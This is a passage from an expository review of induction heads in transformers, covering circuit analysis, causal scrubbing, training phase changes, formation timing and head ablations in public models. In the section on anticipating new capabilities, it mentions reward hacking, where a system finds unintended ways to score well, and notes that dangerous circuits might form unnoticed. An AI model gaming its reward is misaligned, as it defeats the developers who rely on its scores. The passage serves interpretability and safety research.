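Elhage and colleagues also measured the effect of V-composition, in which a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. The two then act as a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Two layers of 12 heads contain 144 such pairs, so they could matter together even if none did individually. To measure their total contribution, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed. They first removed all head outputs, leaving only the direct path. They then restored the outputs that heads compute from the embeddings alone, and finally the outputs that also depend on other heads. The drop in loss at each stage measures how much the added paths contribute. The virtual heads had only a small effect, and most of the benefit of attention came from individual heads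 in the second layer. Because the attention patterns were fixed, this result does not count against K-composition, which the induction head needs.

The original paper made the circuit look simpler than it was. Its diagram of how heads in the two layers interact showed only one significant connection, K-composition with a single previous-token head. Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported that a software bug had made the measure behind the diagram respond strongly to that kind of connection while filtering out others. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head as important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

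### Redwood Research's replication and a stricter test

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained its own two-layer attention-only transformers and found the same arrangement, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. Adam Scherlis described the tests in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealized version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head altogether:

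loss recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the idealized head) / (loss without the head − original loss)

For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to only the first token and exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A] recovered about 65%. Including two-token matches, [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's value therefore came from attention that neither rule describes.

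These substitutions test where the heads attend, but not how the induction head arrives at its attention pattern. Redwood Research later developed a stricter method, described in *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some of the network's activations do not matter, so a researcher can replace those activations with ones from a different text and see whether the behavior persists.

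In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied this method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. They measured the model's loss only on predictions that follow tokens for which induction is especially helpful. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The team tested how much of this 0.053 increase would disappear if the heads received the right text only through the routes in the standard account. In that account, the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and the keys come only from the previous-token head.

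The model recovered 35%. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis step by step:

| Information that reaches the induction heads from the real text | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
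| Also the effect of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The account of copying needed little change. Most of the missing loss came from the queries and keys, which draw on several first-layer heads and on more than one preceding token. The last row shows how specific some of the details are. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the previous-token head skips them and attends from "ve" back to "I". A version that left the relevant first-layer heads untouched reached 91%, but the team preferred the 86% version because it makes more specific claims about what those heads do.

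The team called the standard account "quite incorrect" for these heads. That seems too harsh as a verdict on whether the heads match and copy, since every refinement kept both steps and added information to the match. But it is fair if the standard account is meant to describe the whole circuit. The team described the test to some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 paper and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they too had regarded the simple circuit as an approximation.

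*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests for the same dependence in larger models. It removes eight or nine previous-token heads from three open models and measures how often each model completes a synthetic repeated pattern correctly. The rate falls from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. Removing matched random heads did not reduce the rate in the first two models, but lowered it to 1.30% in OLMoE. The results fit the two-step circuit, but the rates were already so low that they had little room to fall, and most of the drop in OLMoE was not specific to previous-token heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with MLPs.

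### Different circuits with the same behavior

A head can also meet the behavioral definition without K-composition with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position codes directly to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies the position of that occurrence. The induction head then uses Q-composition to move this position forward by one and attends to the result. In A B C D A B, the earlier head would copy position 2, and the induction head would attend to position 3. The models Elhage and colleagues studied could not do this because they add position codes only to queries and keys, so no head can copy a position through the residual stream.

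*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes another variant, in language models that fill in blanks using the text on both sides. At a blank, the current token is a mask symbol, so the induction head can't use it to find a match. First-layer heads therefore have to bring a neighboring token to the blank as well as to the earlier text, and the circuit uses both Q- and K-composition. The copying in the weights is also imperfect. For one induction head, attending to a token made that token the top-scoring output for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary.

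A high score for prefix matching and copying therefore shows what a head does on repeated text, but how the head finds the match can differ between architectures. Since the safety question is about internal algorithms, this is a reason not to infer a large model's circuit from behavioral scores alone.

### Why training produces such simple weights

A person reading a circuit from millions of weights might see a pattern that isn't there. Muşat and colleagues partly address this worry by showing that, in a simplified setting, training must produce weights with a very restricted structure.

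The first model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. It saw a list of items with their labels, then had to give the label of an item. When its weight matrices were expressed in terms of tokens and positions, a single diagonal stripe dominated each one. In the first layer, the stripe made every position attend to the one before. In the second, it matched the current item with the item that the first layer had retrieved. The output matrix then returned the label at the matching position.

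For the proof, they modified the architecture so that each layer's output sits beside its input instead of being added to it, and merged the query and key matrices. The resulting model has 28D² parameters, where D is the dimension of the item and label vectors, or 114,688 parameters when D = 64. They proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the full distribution of data, and that the distribution is unchanged by any rotation of the item, label or position vectors.

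The last assumption simplifies the weights the most. If rotating the data changes nothing, the average training step cannot favor one direction over another. A block of weights that links one kind of vector to itself can then only be a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Other blocks must be zero or follow a similarly simple pattern. This leaves 3 free multiples in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

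In experiments, only three of the 19 directions grew large: one for attending to the preceding item, one for matching it with the query, and one for outputting the label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three and held the rest at zero, the head formed in much the same way and slightly faster. The restriction to 19 directions is a theorem, but the further reduction to three has only been observed in experiments. Neither result covers natural language, where some words are far more common than others and rotating the data would change its distribution. But the experiments show that ordinary gradient descent can learn match-and-copy and very little else on a task that requires looking something up in the context. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a similar division of labor on another synthetic task, with previous-token heads in the first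 layer and induction heads in the second.

### From copying to weighing evidence

The worked example treated a match as all or nothing, but realistic attention weights allow partial matches, which make the circuit more useful. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the circuit as a statistical estimator. An n-gram model predicts the next token by finding earlier places where the last few tokens were the same and counting what came next. Long contexts give precise predictions but rarely recur, so classical language models blend counts from long and short contexts, which is called smoothing.

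D'Angelo and colleagues show that a two-layer induction circuit can do this blending through its attention weights. In their construction, first-layer heads copy the last k tokens into each position. The second-layer head then gives each earlier position a weight of e^(βm), where m is the number of those k tokens that match the current context and β sets how strongly each match counts. (They also allow a separate β for each of the k tokens.) A token's probability is the sum of the weights of the positions where it came next, divided by the sum of all the weights.

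Suppose k = 2 and the earlier text contains one position where both tokens match, ten where one matches and twenty where neither does. X follows the full match, Y follows each partial match, and other tokens follow the rest. Counting only exact matches gives X a probability of 1 from a single example. With β = 2, the weights are 54.6 for the full match, 7.4 for each partial match and 1 for each of the rest, so X gets a probability of 0.37 and Y gets 0.50. With β = 5, X gets 0.94. Very large values of β amount to exact counting, which is how earlier theoretical work had described the circuit.

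A special token at the start of the text adds another kind of smoothing. It can receive a fixed share of the attention whatever the text contains, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. If that constant is 1 and there are only two possible tokens, the result is the coin-flip estimate described earlier.

To check that training finds these solutions, D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences drawn from a five-token vocabulary, in which the probability of the next token depended on the previous two. Each sequence had its own probabilities, which the model had to infer from the sequence. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, the trained models came close to the best possible predictor. When contexts with the same last token had similar probabilities, the models beat every fixed method of adding constants, and a hand-built circuit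 with only two adjustable numbers did as well as a fully trained transformer. A standard two-layer transformer with an MLP learned the same attention patterns.

These sequences are far simpler than text, but the result may help explain why Redwood's exact-match rule fell short, since a head that weighs partial matches will attend to places the rule ignores. It also shows that a network can learn near-optimally from context without searching for a good predictor, because a fixed formula can produce one in a single pass.

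### Applying the checklist

These circuits are the first concrete case for the four questions about context, search, objectives and goals. The answers apply to the mechanism that researchers found in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, and the heads that do fuzzier, more abstract matching in large models may work differently.

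The weights are enough to show that the circuit adapts to context, without running the model. Olsson and colleagues compare it to a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar earlier case and improves as cases accumulate. They also saw no serious alternative explanation for in-context learning in the two-layer attention-only model. One-layer models have simple copying heads too, but their in-context learning scores are much lower.

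It is less clear whether the circuit searches over options, since favoring the best-matching position resembles keeping the best of several candidates. But the circuit is doing a lookup, like finding a name in a phone book, because it weights positions without using the information it will copy from them. In the worked example, position 3 would have received a weight of 0.988 whatever token stood there, even if that token made a poor prediction.

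The match score is not an objective in the 2019 sense, although it ranks the positions and editing it would change which one ranks highest. An objective in that sense has to measure how good an option is, and the match score measures only whether two tokens are alike. If it counted as an objective, every database query would be an optimizer. Copying was worthwhile because it reduced the loss, which shaped the weights during training but does not appear in the circuit. A stack of similar attention layers might be different, because some researchers have shown that it can carry out steps of gradient descent on a small internal model.

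The circuit has no goals about the world. Its inputs are the identities and positions of tokens already in the text, and no part of it represents what would happen after the model outputs C. Its prediction can therefore depend on the earlier text but not on the prediction's consequences.

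## The phase change in training

The weights of a two-layer attention-only model show how an induction head copies, but nobody could read a 13-billion-parameter model this way. Olsson and colleagues therefore studied how models changed during training. If induction heads are the source of in-context learning, the two should appear at the same time in models of any size.

They saved snapshots of all 34 transformers in their study, with one training run per model. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and they saved each one every 50 steps, for 200 snapshots per model. The six larger models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, mostly at step counts that double each time.

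For each snapshot, the researchers measured the overall loss and the in-context learning score. They also ran every head on repeated random tokens and calculated its prefix-matching score, the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy. They recorded the loss on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to reduce those 10,000 numbers to the two combinations that vary most between snapshots. A model's snapshots then trace a path on a two-dimensional plot, and a turn in the path means that training has begun to change the predictions in a different way.

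### A change in every model with two or more layers

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Before this window, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling well beyond that point. In the same window, induction heads appeared and the paths on the map turned sharply.

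The loss curve also showed a small bump, a short period when the loss fell more steeply, but otherwise it flattened steadily. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a bump means that many predictions changed. Learning arithmetic, for instance, would have too small an effect to be visible.

None of this happened in the ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads. The larger models went through the change after only 1 or 2% of their training. Olsson and colleagues called it a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

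"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether the training procedure could have caused the phase change. All models that used the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text might have affected them all at once. But small models trained only on books changed in the same way. The training settings are slightly harder to rule out, because the small models' phase change occurred between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate (the size of each training step) was still rising until 1.5 billion. However, the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no phase change, so the schedule alone can't explain it.

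### "The Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter"

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the window to see which predictions had changed. Most of the differences were in repeated text. The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting its last token, "leys".

The model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the model now predicted " D" instead.

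The error on "Potter" is more informative than the improvement on "leys". Many kinds of improvement would help with "leys", but general improvement in English would be unlikely to make the model worse at "Potter", whereas a copying rule predicts that error. The researchers acknowledged that the passage is only one anecdote, but it connects the change in average loss to the behavior that induction heads produce.

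### A coincidence in time and its possible causes

Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. More than 75% of the final in-context learning score formed in the window, but Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons for caution about crediting induction heads with at least that much.

One limitation is that the large models have few snapshots. The small models have one about every 50 million tokens, or around 50 in the window. The large models have one at 2.15 billion tokens, and for most of them the next two are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one of these falls inside the window. Induction heads and in-context learning could have developed a billion tokens apart in these models without the data showing it.

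Both changes might also have a common cause. The phase change could be when a model learns to use one layer's output in another layer. Induction heads need this ability, but other mechanisms that need it would appear at the same time and might produce part of the improvement. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues considered it possible that, above some size, other heads that combine information across layers contribute more than induction heads. Observing more models of the same kind would not settle this, because a common cause would operate in all of them.

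*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts against the broadest version of this idea, in which all attention patterns emerge in one event. It examines models with about a billion parameters at ten points in training, and compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that send most of their attention to the start-of-text token. In models trained on a web dataset called DCLM, the two formed at token counts that differed by a factor of 10 to 20, one gradually and the other in a sharp jump. But an attention sink doesn't obviously depend on passing information between layers, so the result leaves open whether other multi-layer mechanisms form alongside induction heads.

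Induction heads and in-context learning emerge together in training, which suggests some connection but does not show that the heads produce most in-context learning. Changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different time, or removing them, gives better evidence. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage of training.

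### A constant score with a changing model

The score barely varied with model size, and it also stayed near 0.4 nats from the end of the phase change to the end of training. This is odd because the models kept improving in other ways. For example, their loss at the 50th token continued to fall.

Olsson and colleagues explained the constant score in the same way as the similar scores of small and large models. The same gap in loss is harder to achieve when the loss is already lower. Early on, a model can gain a lot by learning which words commonly follow each other. Later gains require more sophisticated methods and reduce the loss by fewer nats. On this account, the model must be getting better at using context just to keep the score constant, and it may need additional mechanisms. But it is unclear why growing ability and growing difficulty would cancel out so exactly. The researchers also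 suggested that what a model can learn from the context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways. A name invented for a story, for example, is unpredictable until it first appears, however much the model knows. If most of the score comes from cases like this, the same copying mechanism could account for it throughout training.

These explanations have opposite implications for the mechanism, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that just after the phase change a model has a loss of 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and that copying accounts for the whole difference. Much later, the losses are 3.0 and 2.6, so the difference is still 0.4. Copying might still account for all of it. Or copying might account for only 0.2, because the model can now predict many of the repeated words without it, and a mechanism that formed later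 might account for the rest.

There is some evidence that other relevant heads form later. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that function-vector heads emerged after induction heads in models with 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. This order makes a change of mechanism plausible, but it doesn't establish that the later heads took over part of the score.

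Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. The same caution applies to learned optimizers, since the score might not reveal one that formed during the remaining 98% of training.

### Why the improvement is sudden

Training changes weights in small steps, so a sudden improvement needs an explanation. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) attribute it to how the parts of the circuit depend on each other. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled characters, followed by another example of one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to get the answer from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, stayed at 50% accuracy for a while,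 and then quickly reached 99.99%.

The researchers then repeated the training with some steps of the computation already supplied from the start, a method they call clamping. When the model had to learn only the copying step, its loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. The loss also fell almost smoothly when the model had to learn only to match the current character to an earlier one. They concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching, and copying the answer to the output.

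A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this works. Let three numbers a, b and c stand for the strength of the three parts, and suppose the circuit works when their product is 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent increases a at a rate of

(1 − abc) · bc

If b and c are both small, improving a hardly helps, so a grows slowly. The same holds for b and c.

| Strength of a | Rate of growth if b and c are equally strong | Rate of growth if b and c are already 1 |
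|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

When the parts develop together, growth is very slow at first, speeds up about thirtyfold, and then slows again as the product approaches 1. This produces a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss. When two of the parts are already in place, the third approaches its final value smoothly.

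Clamping also showed why changes to the data delayed the jump. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Similar delays in the loss curve can therefore come from different parts of the circuit.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly across training, which suggests that the other obvious explanation, that the model meets some especially instructive text just before the jump, is wrong. When the researchers replaced influential samples in the critical period with influential ones from earlier or later, the replacements worked better than random samples, whatever stage they came from. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that period. The influence of the training data builds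 up steadily, although its effect on behavior is sudden.

### Predicting when the heads form

Muşat and colleagues derived how long the circuit takes to form in their minimal task when the context contains N labeled items. They let training change only the three directions that make up the induction head, and assumed that the vectors for different items and labels did not overlap.

Given a context of N item-label pairs, an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average in which the correct label has a share of roughly 1/N. The model first learns to output this average, which takes time proportional to N. It can then begin to learn matching, but the first layer still provides only a faint record of which item came before each label. The resulting signal is proportional to 1/N², so learning to match takes time proportional to N². Attention to the preceding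 item develops last, and it develops quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use it. Doubling N therefore makes the whole process take about four times as long.

Models trained on real text behave differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the context length C (in tokens) and the batch size B, which is the number of sequences the model sees in each update of its weights. They fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

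N_tokens ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Predictions correlated with observations at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Olsson and colleagues also saw similar timing in small and large models.

Under the formula, doubling the context length lowers the number of updates by about 35% and raises the number of tokens by 30%. This delay in tokens is much smaller than a quadratic law would suggest, probably because longer contexts have opposing effects. A longer context makes it harder to find the right earlier token, but in real text it also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues describe these effects to explain why another team, using a synthetic recall task,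 found that longer contexts delayed induction heads.

The formula doesn't transfer well to every training setup. It predicts that induction heads appear at roughly 0.4 billion tokens in the small Anthropic models, which used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. Olsson and colleagues placed the phase change in those models at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The gap may be partly because the formula predicts when the rise begins, and because Anthropic raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The context length is also well beyond the range used to fit the formula.

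Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it each time. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the repeats were. This makes sense because induction heads predict that whatever followed a token earlier will follow it again.

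Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tried instead to predict the timing from measurements inside the model. While performance on induction was still flat, Dong measured how strongly the best head attended to the previous token and used this to estimate when induction would appear. Dong fitted the method's constants on five models, then tested it on six others without changing them. The median error was about 5%, or between 4% and 13% under different choices of threshold. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and came from two families, so the method may not extend to much larger ones.

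Attention to the previous token, which Dong treats as an early sign, develops last in the task of Muşat and colleagues. This is probably because it has other uses in ordinary text, such as completing common three-word phrases, so training reinforces it before the rest of the circuit exists. In the minimal task, it is useless on its own.

### Several changes when the model must infer a task

An induction head can only give an answer that is already in the context, but few-shot learning often requires more. For example, if a prompt pairs some countries with their capitals and then names a new country, the model has to work out what the pairs have in common and recall a capital the prompt does not mention.

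Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem. Their model saw four items with labels and then had to label a new item. There were three tasks, each with its own fixed assignment of labels to items, and the model had to infer from the examples which one applied. Accuracy rose in three jumps:

- At 30 to 40%, the model ignored the examples and guessed from the new item alone.
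- At about 75%, it used the labels in the examples but not which item each label belonged to.
- At 100%, it first combined each item with its label and then used the pairs to identify the task.

In the middle stage, the model works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks and K items, the model knows two possible labels for the new item, one per task. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and can't be the answer. This happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess. The expected accuracy is 79% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 32. Models restricted to this circuit performed almost exactly as predicted. The circuit also works when the labels are shuffled among the examples, which may be why language models often do well on prompts with incorrect labels.

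The same setup produced a single jump when the answer was available to copy. In-context learning therefore does not always emerge in a single phase change, even in tiny models. The final circuit does more than copy, but in Demski's terms it locates a task instead of learning one, because the model had memorized all three assignments during training.

With two heads per layer instead of one, accuracy rose much more smoothly. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, but different heads took on different roles in parallel, so the changes weren't visible from accuracy alone. By the same reasoning, new circuits may have formed in large language models after 5 billion tokens even though the score stayed flat.

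### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers trained on synthetic tasks often acquire in-context learning and then lose it, even while their training loss is still falling.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked at what changes inside such a model. They again used labeled characters, but each kind of character kept its label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or rely on what it had memorized. To see which it did, they swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the model mostly gave the swapped label, so it was copying. Later it gave the label it had memorized.

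In the final, mixed method, the model still needed the correct label somewhere in the context, but it no longer mattered which character the label was next to. The first-layer heads now attended to the current token instead of the previous one. The second-layer heads, which had served as induction heads, barely changed. The researchers confirmed this by putting the final second layer into snapshots from earlier in training. Snapshots taken after the initial jump behaved much as they had with their original second layer.

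The second-layer heads thus stayed in place while the algorithm they belonged to changed. This is a more serious problem for identifying a mechanism than a constant score, because the function of the heads may change during training even when the heads being tracked are the same.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a general explanation of why a model would learn to generalize first and memorize later. On this view, training always pushes the model towards memorizing a finite set of tasks, but a partly learned version of the memorized solution happens to resemble the general one, so in-context learning appears as a stage on the way to memorization.

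It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) finds a similar pattern in more natural training, where the ability to use context with random tokens emerges early and then fades, while more limited forms remain. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the score had not declined by the end of training. Their training never used the same text twice, so they had less opportunity to replace copying with memory. Fading also depends on the task. When Singh and colleagues made the example in the context identical to the character the model had to label, in-context learning persisted.

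### Anticipating new capabilities

Olsson and colleagues thought the phase change mattered for safety whatever its cause. If a model can gain an ability in a small part of its training, it might gain a dangerous one just as quickly, leaving developers little time to notice. They mentioned reward hacking, in which a system finds unintended ways to score well, as a problem known to appear this way.

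Later work makes the phase change look more predictable than it did in 2022. The training setup largely determines its timing, and parts of the circuit develop before the ability does. Some of the suddenness also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, so a model could move that token from 50,257th place to second without raising accuracy. In their models, the correct token's average rank did improve slightly before accuracy rose.

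But these predictions require knowing what to look for. Dong chose previous-token attention as an early sign after researchers had identified the induction head and its components, and predictions based on 200 randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing. Developers who don't know which circuit underlies a future ability have no equivalent signal to monitor. The overall loss is a poor substitute, since it showed a bump for induction heads only because copying improves so many predictions at once. A circuit for planning or pursuing a goal might affect far fewer tokens, and could form without visibly changing the loss curve.

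## What happens when architectures are altered or heads removed

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training, but a common cause could explain this, so researchers have also altered the architecture and removed heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues did both in small models, and others have since removed heads from public models with up to 20 billion parameters.

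### Smeared keys

An induction head's keys have to hold a record of the previous token, which normally takes an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues built the record into the architecture instead. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at position j − 1:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α during training, and the logistic function σ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

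In the sequence A B C D A B, suppose the last B's query scores 6 against an ordinary key for B and 0 against any other key. If σ(α) is 0.1, nine tenths of the key at C comes from the B before it, so C scores 5.4. Each B scores only 0.6, and C gets 97% of the attention. If σ(α) is 0.5, C and both Bs score 3, and C's share falls to 32%. A single layer can therefore contain a working induction head if training makes σ(α) small enough.

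If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than a control model with ordinary keys and the same training.

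The one-layer result also weakens the idea that in-context learning improves because a model learns to pass information between layers, since this model has only one. But the result doesn't isolate copying, because a key that holds two adjacent tokens would also let a head attend to particular word pairs. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and rated the evidence as weak for large models. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

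*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a change in the opposite direction. These models have an extra output component that copies tokens from the context, so less copying is left to their attention heads. At 1.7 billion parameters, they repeated random sequences better than ordinary models but had far fewer induction heads. A test with sequences of 128 tokens found 4, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Ordinary transformers therefore seem to form induction heads because copying is useful and nothing else in the network does it. Across architectures, at least, the number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies.

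### The 2022 ablations

Ablating a head means removing its output from a trained model to see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on snapshots of their small models, removing one head at a time and remeasuring the in-context learning score. They kept the attention patterns the same as in the intact model, so the ablations measure the information a head supplies but not its influence on where later heads attend.

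In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from the context or from its general knowledge of language. Damaging that knowledge makes the model rely more on the context, so the gap between early and late tokens widens even though the model has become worse.

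The ablations gave broadly similar results in small models with MLP layers, but Olsson and colleagues considered them only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from heads. An MLP layer can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head also disrupts whatever the MLP computed from it, and the resulting loss of in-context learning no longer measures that head's own contribution. Removing heads one at a time can also hide the importance of two heads that do the same job.

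Olsson and colleagues listed two exceptions to the general pattern as unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" omits a full set of ablations on the large models because of the computation required. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters N, and the computation needed to ablate each head is proportional to N, so the total grows as N^1.33. A model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much computation. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads, so testing each one at all 14 snapshots would have taken 22,400 ablations,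 each on 10,000 texts.

For large models, the case therefore rested on correlation and on analogy with small ones. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models of all sizes looked alike in their measurements, and asked why a change of mechanism would not show up there. They also said that extrapolating from small models to large ones is a matter of judgment, since the two often behave very differently.

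### Removing heads from public models

It takes much less computation to rank the heads by their prefix-matching scores, remove the top few percent together, and compare the result with removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova did this with two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They replaced each selected head's output with its average over unrelated text, which removes the information the head carries about the prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

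In their simplest tasks, the prompt contained letter sequences with arbitrary labels. "X H X H" was "Foo" because it repeats a pair, and "Z E W F" was "Bar". The model had to label a new sequence, and guessing would be right half the time. Other tasks used word pairs, such as a fruit and an animal for one label and a piece of furniture and a profession for the other. These are some of the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt:

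| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

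In Llama-3-8B, 1% is only about ten heads. To check that these heads matter because they match patterns, Crosbie and Shutova also kept them but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On repeated letters, doing this to the top 1% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing them did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% reduced accuracy to 61.2%, which was worse than removing the heads. This may be because a head that attends to the wrong places does more harm than one with a constant output.

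They also tested standard language tasks, measuring how much a model gains from ten examples compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 64% on a test of whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On a sentiment test, the model without these induction heads did slightly worse with ten examples than with none. Hate speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

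This is good evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in models of useful size. But in all these tasks, the answer is one of a few labels already in the prompt. A model can do well by finding the most similar example and copying its label, which is close to what an induction head does. The result may not extend to tasks with answers that are not in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova also acknowledge that removing heads can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

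Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, found a similar effect in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that handles both text and speech. They gave it written sentences paired with recordings, then asked it to speak a new sentence. Zeroing the outputs of the 50 heads with the strongest prefix matching reduced performance substantially, while zeroing those of 50 random heads had only a small effect. Their abstract says the ability disappears completely, but they describe a weaker effect in the results. The new sentence shared no words with the examples, so the model couldn't copy a whole answer, but it could still match short sounds because each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds.

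### Backups and chains

Removing a single head can have little effect even when the task is pure copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and tested how well they completed repeated sequences. Compared with removing each of 24 random heads, the effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M and weaker but still significant in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 family it was weak or not significant.

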